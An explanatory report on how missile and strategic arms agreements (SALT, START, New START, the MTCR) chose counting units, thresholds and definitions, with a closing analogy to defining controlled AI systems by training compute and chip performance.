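# Numerical Thresholds and Counting Rules in Missile and Strategic Arms Agreements, and Their Use in Defining Controlled AI Systems

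## The agreements and what they could not observe directly

Strategic arms agreements limit the long-range weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, could use to strike each other's territory with nuclear warheads. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it cannot show whether the missile inside carries one warhead or ten. A missile's maximum range is also hard to observe, because it depends on the weight of the payload, and the missile's owner can hide some of that range by never testing it fully. Negotiators therefore wrote rules that substituted measurable quantities for the ones they wanted to limit. In the longer treaties, these rules fill many more pages than the numerical limits.

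### The weapons and their parts

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts along an arc, which passes through space for the longest-range types. A cruise missile flies more like a small aircraft. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), better known as SALT II, defines it as an unmanned, self-propelled, guided vehicle that depends on aerodynamic lift for most of its path. An air-launched cruise missile (ALCM) is one released from an aircraft.

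The same negotiators defined an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) as a land-based ballistic missile that can fly more than about 5,500 km. They took this figure from the gap between the two mainlands at its narrowest, measured from the northeastern edge of the United States to the northwestern edge of the Soviet Union. They set no minimum range for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), presumably because a submarine can carry a short-range missile close to its target.

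Heavy bombers were harder to define, because no single measurement separates a bomber that can cross an ocean and attack from one that cannot. The drafters instead listed bombers by name, including the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev types. They also counted any future type that could do the same job in a similar or superior manner, and any type equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 km.

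A warhead on a ballistic missile travels inside a reentry vehicle, which carries it back through the atmosphere. During the 1970s both countries began putting several reentry vehicles on one missile and sending each to a separate target. These are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). By May 1979 ICBMs had been flight-tested with up to ten reentry vehicles and SLBMs with up to fourteen, and the SALT II negotiators made those figures the treaty's maximums. A missile's throw-weight is the combined weight of its reentry vehicles, the mechanism that releases and aims them, and its decoys. It indicates how many warheads the missile could carry later, regardless of how many it carries now.

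Diplomats call a state's own remote monitoring, for instance by satellite and radar, "national technical means". In Article XV of SALT II, each party promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. But the article did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

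### From SALT I to New START

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, SALT I, ended on 26 May 1972 with two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement capped the number of ICBM and SLBM launchers. The parties checked compliance only by satellite, with no inspectors on the ground, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). The United States was then fitting its missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs), but the extra warheads did not change the American total because the Interim Agreement counted launchers.

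Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It set a combined ceiling of 2,400 on missile launchers and heavy bombers, due to fall to 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower ceilings within that total for weapons with MIRVs. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, the US Senate did not ratify the treaty. The Soviet Union did not ratify it either, so it never became binding law, but both governments kept to its terms until 1986. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022), Ronald Reagan then abandoned it over alleged Soviet violations, one of which depended on whether a missile was a new type.

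Two very different agreements date from 1987. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km and let each other's inspectors check. The United States withdrew in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a prohibited cruise missile. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began in April 1987 as an understanding among seven governments about what they would refuse to export. The founders were Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

 

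The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, followed in 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved before the treaty could take effect, and START I entered into force only in 1994, once the successor states had joined. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022) gives the main limits for each side as 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 6,000 warheads and 3,600 metric tons of throw-weight. The parties exchanged data on the number and location of their weapons, and each could send inspectors at short notice. The treaty expired on 5 December 2009.

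In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed that their countries would each reduce their strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012, but the treaty had no counting rules or verification measures of its own. New START superseded it. The two countries signed New START on 8 April 2010, brought it into force on 5 February 2011 and in 2021 used the single five-year extension it allowed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The treaty limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. The warhead total included the actual number of warheads on missiles but counted one per bomber, however many the bomber could carry. Warheads counted by a treaty's rules are called "accountable" warheads, and their number can differ from the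 number physically present.

### After New START

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Putin had offered to respect the numerical limits for another year. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wrote in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Donald Trump turned the offer down. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that, according to Moscow, Washington never replied. US officials denied reports of an informal deal to keep the limits.

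Even if Washington had accepted, the offer would have kept the treaty's numerical limits but not its definitions or verification, as Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein discussed in a podcast two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). Lewis argued that without agreed definitions, each government decides for itself what counts as a deployed strategic weapon. He gave the example of the Oreshnik, a Russian missile that Putin can call an ICBM or an intermediate-range weapon as it suits him.

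As of late September, DeCamp saw no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. This is better evidence about launchers than about warheads, because new silos show up in satellite pictures. American submarines could return to sea with more warheads on each missile and, as Lewis observed, the Russians would not know.

Trump wants any new treaty to include China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, which gives China little reason to accept limits. Russia has responded that Britain and France should also be included.

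The three presidents met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. One reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and the other promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration contained no specific reductions and no timetable for negotiations, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*. Xiaodon Liang pointed out in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) that Xi Jinping's own statement omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will engage, which may prove significant. But a day after the summit, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for saying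 that formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or among the three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). No negotiations were under way in early December.

### Rivals and suppliers

The SALT, INF and START agreements were bargains between rivals in which each side limited its own forces in return for limits on the other's, and expected the other to exploit any loose wording. SALT II is included because it was designed as such a bargain, though it never became legally binding. A counting rule in such an agreement has to rely only on what both sides can check, and give both the same total for the same missiles.

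The MTCR is an arrangement among suppliers, who coordinate what they will refuse to sell to others. Would-be buyers have made no commitments under it. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021) counts 35 members. Participation is voluntary, each government makes its own export decisions, and no member can veto another's sale. The regime has no penalties, although US law separately requires sanctions for some transfers. Category I, its most tightly controlled class of goods, carries a "strong presumption to deny". The rule that defines this class therefore has a more modest purpose than a treaty's counting rule. Licensing officials use it to identify which applications to treat as presumptively forbidden. An exporter who interprets the rule loosely can make a sale that other members dislike, but the sale does not upset an agreed balance of forces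 between them.

Three conventions recur across these agreements. A threshold is the value of a measurable property above which controls apply, such as the MTCR's line at a range of 300 km with a 500 kg payload. An attribution rule assigns a fixed quantity to every item of a type, regardless of what each one carries. START, for example, counted eight warheads for each Soviet bomber equipped with long-range nuclear ALCMs. Rules for telling variants apart rely on features the other side can check, such as a visible difference that shows whether an aircraft can perform a controlled mission.

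### The similar problem in AI

An AI model consists largely of its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine what the model produces from a given input. Large models have billions of weights. Anyone with a copy of them, the accompanying software and suitable chips can run the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second.

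A government that wanted an agreement on AI would care mostly about what a system can do, for example whether it can help someone break into a power grid. Nobody can determine that by inspecting the model's weights. Tests help, but they can miss abilities that testers did not think to look for or failed to draw out. Satellites can find a large data centre and its power supply, much as they can find a missile silo, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model, or which one. Drafters would therefore need stand-ins for capability, and training compute and the number and performance of chips are obvious candidates. They would also have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one, and how to tell a controlled system from a permitted one built on the same hardware.

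The arms agreements do not address AI, so this comparison is an inference from how they work. The distinction between rivals and suppliers also seems to apply to AI. A country that restricts chip exports needs a threshold its own licensing officials can apply, as MTCR members do. Two rivals that agreed to cap each other's training runs would need a number that both could check, and each would have to expect the other to look for ways around it.

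## Choosing what to count: launchers, missiles, warheads or throw-weight

Negotiators have to agree on what to count before they can argue about a number. In the strategic arms talks, they could count launchers (silos and submarine tubes), the missiles inside them, the warheads on the missiles, or throw-weight. The United States and the Soviet Union had built very different forces, so each looked stronger by some of these measures than by others.

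Launchers were the easiest to count, because silos stay where they are and take a long time to build. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) rated American confidence in monitoring most of SALT II's counting provisions as high or "high-moderate", and described limits on the qualities of weapons as far harder to check. But a silo's purpose was not always clear. In 1973 American intelligence found new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields, about 150 of them according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study of the Soviet record. Washington did not close the matter until early 1977, after concluding that they were launch-control posts.

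A launcher count does not cover spare missiles, which a country can store and load after firing the first ones. Missiles are much easier to hide than silos, so negotiators mostly controlled them through rules tied to launchers. SALT II allowed one missile per launcher at deployment areas, plus those needed for maintenance and training, and banned systems for rapid reloading. START I counted every deployed launcher as holding one missile, even when it was empty.

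Warheads are closest to what each side feared, but they can't be seen from outside the missile. The US government's commentary on START I, available from the Federation of American Scientists as *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, explains that a warhead under that treaty is "not a physical object, but a unit of account". The parties assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads. Bombers were even harder to count this way, since one aircraft can carry different loads on different days. In a RAND study for the US Air Force, *Key Issues for the Strategic Offensive Force Reduction Portion*, Warner, Kent and DeValk (1985) suggested limiting bombers by takeoff weight, which analysts can estimate from dimensions visible to satellites.

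Throw-weight indicates how many warheads a force could carry later and how large an area an attacker could blanket with explosions. Warner and colleagues estimated that if the United States spread several hundred warheads on hardened vehicles across 10,000 square miles, a Soviet attack on them would need more than 2 million kg of throw-weight, or about 250 of the largest Soviet missiles. But photographs do not show throw-weight, so START I needed one protocol for measuring it and another for sharing telemetry, the data a missile transmits by radio during a test flight.

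An invented example shows how the choice of unit affects a comparison of two arsenals. Country A has 300 light missiles, each with one warhead and a throw-weight of 1 tonne, and 100 heavy missiles, each with four warheads and a throw-weight of 8 tonnes. Country B has 250 missiles, each with six warheads and a throw-weight of 1.5 tonnes.

| Unit | Country A | Country B | Invented limit | Who has to cut |
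|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 400 | 250 | 300 | A, by 100 |
| Warheads | 700 | 1,500 | 1,000 | B, by 500 |
| Throw-weight (tonnes) | 1,100 | 375 | 600 | A, by 500 |

If only launchers are limited, A can scrap 100 light missiles and lose just 100 warheads, while B can add 50 missiles with 300 warheads. If only warheads are limited, B has to retire 84 missiles or take warheads off them, and A can put three more warheads on each heavy missile. If only throw-weight is limited, A has to retire 63 heavy missiles, and B can add 150 missiles with 900 warheads.

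B's missiles carry one warhead for every quarter-tonne of throw-weight. At that ratio, A's existing force could carry 4,400 warheads, if A's engineers could fit them. A would therefore prefer to limit warheads, and B would prefer to limit launchers or throw-weight.

### The SALT I freeze and multiple warheads

The 1972 Interim Agreement, whose text is in NTI's *SALT I*, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. It also capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, and allowed both to modernize and replace their missiles. The Soviet Union kept its lead in ICBM launchers, with 1,618 to the American 1,054. *SALT II*, a history of the talks by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, describes the higher Soviet ceilings as compensation for American advantages in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy.

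After that, the number of warheads grew while the number of launchers was frozen. According to data the two governments exchanged for SALT II, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979), the Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBM launchers in both November 1978 and June 1979, but the number equipped for MIRVs rose from 576 to 608. By spring 1986, according to figures that Warner and colleagues compiled, the Soviet Union had 6,418 warheads on 1,396 ICBMs and the United States had 2,117 on 1,017. Both countries then had fewer ICBM launchers than in 1972.

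The freeze did not cause this growth on the American side, because the United States had already developed and deployed MIRVs. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the programme, traces the American idea to 1960–1964. The first flight test came in 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, and the three-warhead Minuteman III entered service in 1970, two years before the agreement. American briefing notes from the month of signature, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), projected that MIRVs would raise the Minuteman force from about 1,100 reentry vehicles to about 2,100. The notes include no plans for more land-based launchers, so the freeze did not stop the United States from building any it had intended to build.

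The Soviet case is less clear. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the talks. The freeze prevented further increases of that kind, which must have made adding warheads to each missile more attractive. But the Soviet Union first successfully tested a MIRV in August 1973, fifteen months after the agreement was signed, when it was also flight-testing three new ICBMs. Programmes of that size take years, so these had probably begun well before the freeze.

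The fairer criticism of the negotiators is that they left MIRVs out when they could have included them. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon argued in Arms Control Wonk (2016) that a ban on further flight tests would have been feasible to monitor without inspectors, and an official advisory committee told the Nixon administration so. In Krepon's view, the United States wanted freedom of action. One of the main justifications for MIRVs was as a hedge against Soviet missile defences. John S. Foster, who led for the Pentagon in these debates, made this case in a passage Krepon quotes in *Why MIRV?*, and thought MIRVs were negotiable if the Soviet Union did not try to protect its cities. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty then restricted such defences, but the United States continued to deploy MIRVs.

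By May 1973 Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, favoured a ban on putting MIRVs on any more land-based missiles. The ban would have left the United States with 350 land-based missiles carrying MIRVs and the Soviet Union with none. According to the OSD Historical Office, there was no chance that the Soviet Union would agree to this after the August test succeeded.

### The dispute over "heavy" missiles

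In SALT I, the United States tried to limit the size of Soviet missiles. It was most worried about the SS-9, then the largest Soviet ICBM. (The SS numbers are American designations.) Article II of the Interim Agreement prohibited converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but did not define "light" or "heavy".

The American delegation wanted to define a heavy ICBM, but the Soviet delegation said no definition was necessary. On 26 May 1972, the day of signature, the Americans stated that they would consider any ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM now operational". That missile was the Soviet SS-11, at 69 cubic metres, and the Heritage Foundation gives the American dividing line as 70 cubic metres. The Soviet negotiators had made clear that they did not agree, so the statement bound only the United States.

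The two sides did agree not to "significantly" increase silo dimensions, which both delegations understood to mean an increase of no more than 10–15 percent. But they did not settle whether the allowance applied to depth, diameter or both. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume depends on its depth and the square of its diameter. Making it 15 percent deeper adds 15 percent to the volume, making it 15 percent wider adds 32 percent (1.15² = 1.32), and doing both adds 52 percent (1.15³ = 1.52). Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, insisted that the full 15 percent applied to one dimension only.

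The Soviet Union then began replacing the SS-11 with the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, some 45 percent more than the SS-11. American intelligence detected no silo enlarged beyond the agreed range. A silo has to be wider than its missile, and the agreement did not limit how much of the gap a new missile could fill. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the SS-19 had circumvented the safeguards the United States thought it had obtained.

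Washington raised the matter in early 1975, without alleging a breach, in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for compliance questions. According to a State Department account printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the missile's size was "not a violation", and the complaint was meant to stress how much the distinction mattered. The commission soon deferred the question to the SALT II negotiators.

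The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that analysts study Soviet negotiating tactics for hints of future weapons that Moscow was trying to protect. This seems a sensible lesson from the episode, because a delegation that resists defining a term may already be developing something the definition would cover.

SALT II defined heavy ICBMs by weight instead of volume. An ICBM was heavy if its launch-weight (the weight of the fully loaded missile) or its throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM either side had deployed at signature. An agreed understanding identified that missile as the SS-19, which the Soviets called the RS-18. The United States had thus given up on classifying the SS-19 as heavy and instead made it the upper limit for light ICBMs. The negotiators capped heavy ICBMs in the same way, by barring any new ICBM that exceeded the launch-weight or throw-weight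 of the SS-18, the heaviest missile in the heavy class.

The definition gave no figure in kilograms, so the Soviet side did not have to disclose the SS-19's weight there. This presumably made agreement easier, but each government had to rely on its own knowledge of the reference missile.

SALT II also turned the silo rule into a limit on volume, which could be no more than 32 percent above the original. Increasing the diameter alone by 15 percent adds about that much volume, so the drafters appear to have adopted the most generous version of the one-dimension reading. The treaty defined the original volume as the silo's internal volume on 26 May 1972 or on the day it became operational, whichever was later.

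### SALT II's nested ceilings

American officials disagreed about the main unit for SALT II. James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, wanted rough equality in throw-weight because he believed that equal numbers of launchers, or even of warheads, would not protect American missiles from a surprise attack. Kissinger paid more attention to what the Soviet side might accept. He asked "how do we define equality" and listed four possible answers. At one stage he settled on an ideal limit of 6.5 million pounds (about 2,950 tonnes) of throw-weight for each side, but he doubted that the American negotiator could obtain it.

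Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev chose to count delivery vehicles, a term that covers both missile launchers and bombers. At Vladivostok in November 1974 they agreed on limits of 2,400 in total and 1,320 with MIRVs, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The final treaty had four ceilings, each covering a subset of the weapons counted under the one before. The table's 1979 totals are sums of the declared data, and its 1986 totals are sums of the figures from Warner and colleagues.

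| SALT II ceiling | What counted | US, 1979 | USSR, 1979 | US, 1986 | USSR, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 | All ICBM and SLBM launchers and heavy bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 | 1,928 | 2,520 |
| 1,320 | MIRV launchers, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,049 | 752 | 1,296 | 1,194 |
| 1,200 | MIRV launchers only | 1,046 | 752 | 1,198 | 1,154 |
| 820 | MIRV launchers for ICBMs only | 550 | 608 | 550 | 818 |

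The overall ceiling also covered long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, and the 1,320 and 1,200 ceilings covered those with MIRVs, but neither country had any such missiles in 1979. The 1986 totals include only active bombers, whereas SALT II also counted those in storage.

The nested limits let each country choose its own mix of weapons. A country with the full 820 ICBM launchers for MIRVs could have another 380 MIRV launchers on submarines, 120 bombers with cruise missiles, and 930 launchers or bombers of other kinds, which would bring it to the overall ceiling of 2,250. It could replace cruise-missile bombers with more submarine launchers only until it reached the limit of 1,200 MIRV launchers. The lowest ceiling applied to accurate land-based missiles with several warheads each, the weapons that worried American planners most.

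The inner ceilings were well above what either side had in 1979, and both countries later used most of the room for growth. By 1986 the Soviet Union was two short of the 820 ceiling and the United States two short of the 1,200 ceiling. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and suggests that both governments planned around the ceilings even though the treaty never took legal effect. The outer ceiling had less effect because its required cuts depended on the treaty entering into force, and the Soviet total stayed above 2,400.

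SALT II also capped the number of warheads on each type of missile, but it did not limit the total number of warheads or total throw-weight.

### Several units at once in START I

The START I negotiators set limits in all three units. The Congressional Research Service (1982) could not tell whether Ronald Reagan's original proposal covered only deployed missiles or their launchers as well. The 1991 treaty counted a deployed missile and its launcher as one item. The declared figures are for September 1990.

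| START I limit | Ceiling | US, 1990 | USSR, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
| Heavy ICBMs | 154 | 0 | 308 |
| Warheads on heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | 0 | 3,080 |
| Missile throw-weight (tonnes) | 3,600 | 2,361 | 6,626 |

A further ceiling limited warheads on mobile ICBMs to 1,100. As in the invented example, which side was ahead depended on the unit counted. The Soviet Union led in delivery vehicles, the United States led slightly in total warheads because of its bombers, and the Soviet Union had almost three times the throw-weight of the United States.

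Each limit made up for a weakness in another. A ceiling of 1,600 delivery vehicles alone would have given both countries reason to load every missile fully, as they did after SALT I. The ceiling of 6,000 warheads allowed an average of 3.75 per delivery vehicle. But a country could meet a warhead limit by removing warheads from large missiles, then put them back if the treaty collapsed. The throw-weight ceiling reduced that reserve capacity, at least for the Soviet Union. American throw-weight was already so low that it could have grown by half without exceeding the ceiling.

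The negotiators could have merged the units. Warner and colleagues proposed a composite called "strategic weapon stations", which combined a missile's throw-weight with the number of reentry vehicles it carried. They put the Soviet lead in missiles as equivalent to 460 American bombers armed with cruise missiles by throw-weight alone, but only 220 by the composite measure. They saw this as an advantage in bargaining, since a smaller gap is easier to close. The difference also shows how much the result would have depended on the relative importance given to throw-weight and reentry vehicles, and each side would have had reason to prefer a different balance.

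Separate ceilings avoided that argument and let the two countries make different concessions. The Soviet Union had to halve its heavy ICBMs and cut its throw-weight by 46 percent, while the United States had to do neither. In return, the counting rules probably put the warhead total for American bombers well below the number of weapons deployed.

### The Moscow Treaty's missing rules

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited strategic warheads but had no counting rules, so the two governments had no common method to calculate how close either was to the limit.

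American bombers show how large the uncertainty could be. *The "New START" Agreement* (Ford, 2010) counts 44 nuclear-capable B-52s, able to carry 20 weapons each, and 16 B-2s, able to carry 16 each. Counted by capacity, these bombers add 1,136 warheads to the American total. Under New START's rule of one warhead per bomber, they add 60. If only loaded weapons count, bombers with empty bays add none. The difference between the highest and lowest figures is more than half of the Moscow Treaty's upper limit of 2,200 warheads.

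Christopher Ford also pointed out that New START's ceiling of 1,550 was about 30 percent below the top of the Moscow Treaty's range of 1,700 to 2,200, but less than 9 percent below the bottom. The real numbers were classified, so the public could not tell which comparison was closer to the truth.

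## Setting a threshold and defining how it is measured: 300 km and 500 kg

The Missile Technology Control Regime's main threshold places a rocket or unmanned aircraft in Category I if it can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. This rule is hard to apply because the same missile flies a shorter distance with a heavier load, and its maker chooses which combination to advertise.

### Where the numbers came from

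The regime grew out of American worries about nuclear weapons. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) lists the events that alarmed US officials: a South Korean ballistic missile test in 1978, an Iraqi attempt to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India's test of a space launcher in 1980 and a German company's rocket test in Libya in 1981. In November 1982, Ronald Reagan told US agencies to restrain the spread of nuclear-capable missiles and to enlist other supplier countries in the effort. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) dates the negotiations with the six allies to 1983–1987.

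Richard Speier helped negotiate the guidelines as a Pentagon official. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* quotes his later explanation that 500 kg is "the mass of a relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon". He described 300 km as the strategic distance in the most compact theatres where anyone thought nuclear weapons were likely to be used. A first-person account in the Arms Control Association's *Complementary or Competitive?* gives the same reasons and adds that the designers wanted "a clear engineering definition" to separate exports that officials could judge case by case from those they should presume to refuse.

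These are recollections, but the reasoning was given at the time. Bowen traces the phrase about compact theatres to a State Department press briefing on 16 April 1987, the day the governments announced the regime. The agreement between the two accounts carries some weight because Speier was not inclined to favour the department. In the foreword to Speier's history of the negotiations, *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), Vann Van Diepen, who led American work on the regime for many years, warns readers of the author's "dislike of the State Department".

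The published guidelines do not explain the 300 km and 500 kg figures. The U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987) refers only to missiles whose performance "exceeds stated parameters" and gives the two numbers in a summary of the list of controlled items.

The explanations also differ slightly on 300 km. A Canadian government release, which Ozga summarizes, links the figure to distances in most of the theatres where governments might consider using nuclear missiles, rather than in the smallest ones. The Canadians also described it as a convenient and achievable basis for export controls, which suggests the negotiators did not derive it from geography alone. Bowen places the theatres mainly in the Middle East.

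The 500 kg limit was cautious. Britain's first small nuclear bomb weighed about 900 kg, and France's first light warhead about 1,500 kg. If a new nuclear state's first warhead were similarly heavy, any missile that could carry it 300 km would be well inside Category I.

Many manned aircraft can carry 500 kg for 300 km, but the guidelines exclude them. According to Bowen, a Reagan administration official argued at the announcement that missiles offered far more speed and surprise than aircraft. The official also saw "no feasible way" to impose comparable controls on the world aircraft market, which was worth tens of billions of dollars a year. This second argument concerns what suppliers could agree to control, and would apply however dangerous the aircraft were.

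### The two categories and the 1993 extension

Category I covers complete systems (Item 1 of the Annex, the regime's list of controlled goods) and their major subsystems (Item 2). The subsystems include rocket stages, reentry vehicles, engines, guidance sets and the mechanisms that arm and detonate a warhead.

The drafters extended the main threshold to some missile parts. Under the July 1994 Annex, which accompanies the guidelines in the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993), a guidance set belonged to Category I if its error was no more than 3.33 percent of the missile's range. At a range of 300 km, an error of 3.33 percent means that half the payloads land within 10 km of the target. That is too inaccurate for hitting a building with ordinary explosives, but it might be enough for a nuclear attack on a large city.

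A system that contains a Category I item is also Category I, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. Without this rule, an exporter could sell a controlled engine by installing it in an otherwise permitted product.

Category II covers everything else in the Annex, including propellants, structural materials, test equipment and many other goods with civilian uses. Governments review these exports case by case.

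The 1987 guidelines set a strong presumption of denial for Category I exports but allow rare exceptions. A member may approve a sale only after the buyer's government has given binding undertakings and the seller's government has accepted responsibility for ensuring that the buyer uses the item only as stated. The buyer must promise not to modify, copy or pass on the item without consent.

Christopher Ford, by then a senior State Department official, compared this to the presumption of innocence, which evidence can overcome. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020) complained that most observers and participants had treated the presumption as a simple ban. He was defending an American decision to relax controls on some drones, so he had a reason to emphasize flexibility. But the text supports his reading, since a ban would not need conditions for exceptions.

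The guidelines are stricter about factories. "Until further notice", members will not authorize any transfer of Category I production facilities, and the provision for rare exceptions does not apply. The guidelines do not explain the difference. A likely reason is that a country that buys a factory, rather than a fixed number of missiles, can keep making missiles and may start selling them.

In January 1993 the members extended the regime to cover chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. The existing limits of 300 km and 500 kg were poorly suited to this wider scope. The British minister Douglas Hogg had told Parliament that governments set them to combat the spread of delivery systems for nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1991). Chemical and biological warheads can be much lighter than 500 kg, and Ozga noted that they fit on small rockets well below both limits.

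The members kept the two numbers and added controls below them. Under the new guidelines, the strong presumption to deny also applies to any missile, listed or not, if a government judges that the buyer intends to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction. A short-range rocket that the Annex does not cover can therefore be treated the same way as a Category I missile.

They also added Item 19, which they implemented on 1 July 1993, according to Ozga. It places complete rockets and unmanned aircraft in Category II if they can fly at least 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg that far. A British minister summarized Category II as covering "all other missiles" with a range of 300 km or more (Hansard, 1996). If a rocket can carry only 50 kg for 300 km, for example, officials review its export case by case and apply the strong presumption of refusal only if they suspect the buyer's intentions.

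The Arms Control Association describes the intent rule as more difficult and subjective than the original test, which seems right. Two governments with the same engineering data should reach similar figures for a missile's range, but they can easily disagree about what a buyer plans to do with it. The numerical threshold remained useful after 1993 because officials could apply it to the most capable systems without arguing about the buyer's plans.

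### What counts as range and payload

The July 1994 Annex defined "production" and "microcircuit" but not "range" or "payload", the two quantities the threshold depends on. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (14 March 2024) defines both in detail.

Range is the maximum distance a system can travel in stable flight, measured along the Earth's surface beneath its path. Officials assume full fuel tanks, no wind and a standard atmosphere, which is a reference table of air conditions at each altitude. For an unmanned aircraft, they measure a one-way trip at the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude. A reconnaissance drone that can fly 200 km out and return therefore has a range of at least 400 km.

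Officials also disregard external limits on a flight, such as operating restrictions or the reach of a radio link. If a drone has fuel for 1,000 km but its operator loses radio contact after 150 km, officials count its range as 1,000 km. The buyer could install a different link or program the drone to fly without one.

For rockets, officials assume whichever trajectory gives the greatest distance. This matters for sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments almost straight up and let them fall back. In the simplest model, a projectile with launch speed v rises to a height of v²/2g if fired vertically, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, but travels a distance of v²/g if fired at 45 degrees. The distance is twice the height. A sounding rocket that lifts 500 kg of instruments to 150 km would have a range of about 300 km if someone tilted the launcher, so it would be on the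 line even if no one had ever fired it sideways. (This ignores air resistance, the time the engine burns and the curvature of the Earth.)

Payload is all the mass a system can carry or deliver and does not use to maintain flight. The Annex lists what counts as payload for each kind of vehicle. For a ballistic missile whose reentry vehicles separate from it, the payload includes the reentry vehicles, the decoys and most of the mechanism that releases them, so it is close to what the strategic arms treaties called throw-weight. For a space launcher, it includes the satellites and the adapters that hold them.

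A cruise missile's payload includes its warhead, the arming and fuzing devices, and any supporting structures that can be removed without compromising the missile's structural integrity. If a maker advertises a 440 kg warhead, and the missile also has 25 kg of arming and fuzing equipment and 40 kg of removable mountings, the payload is 505 kg, above the 500 kg threshold. The maker might try to lower the official figure by building the mountings into the airframe, though the missile would be no less capable.

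The Annex also says that a government reviewing an application to export a complete rocket or unmanned aircraft must "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload. The 1994 version had the same rule. The rule contains no formula, so each government does its own calculation.

The trade-off between range and payload matters for the Soviet Scud-B, which Moscow sold widely in the Middle East. Bowen gives its range as 280 km, which appears to be below the 300 km threshold, but its standard warhead weighs nearly a tonne, and it can fly farther with half that load. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States treated Scuds as above the threshold and in 1998 had to make an exception to its membership policy so that Ukraine could keep them.

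These rules all measure inherent capability, meaning what a system could do by design. Item 1 covers systems "capable of" delivering 500 kg to 300 km, a phrase the drafters defined broadly to include anything suitable for a purpose, even if nobody has configured or modified it for that. A "specially designed" part, by contrast, has only one use. The term "designed or modified" falls between the two. For example, a titanium-coated pump made for a missile qualifies even though a factory could use it for corrosive fluids.

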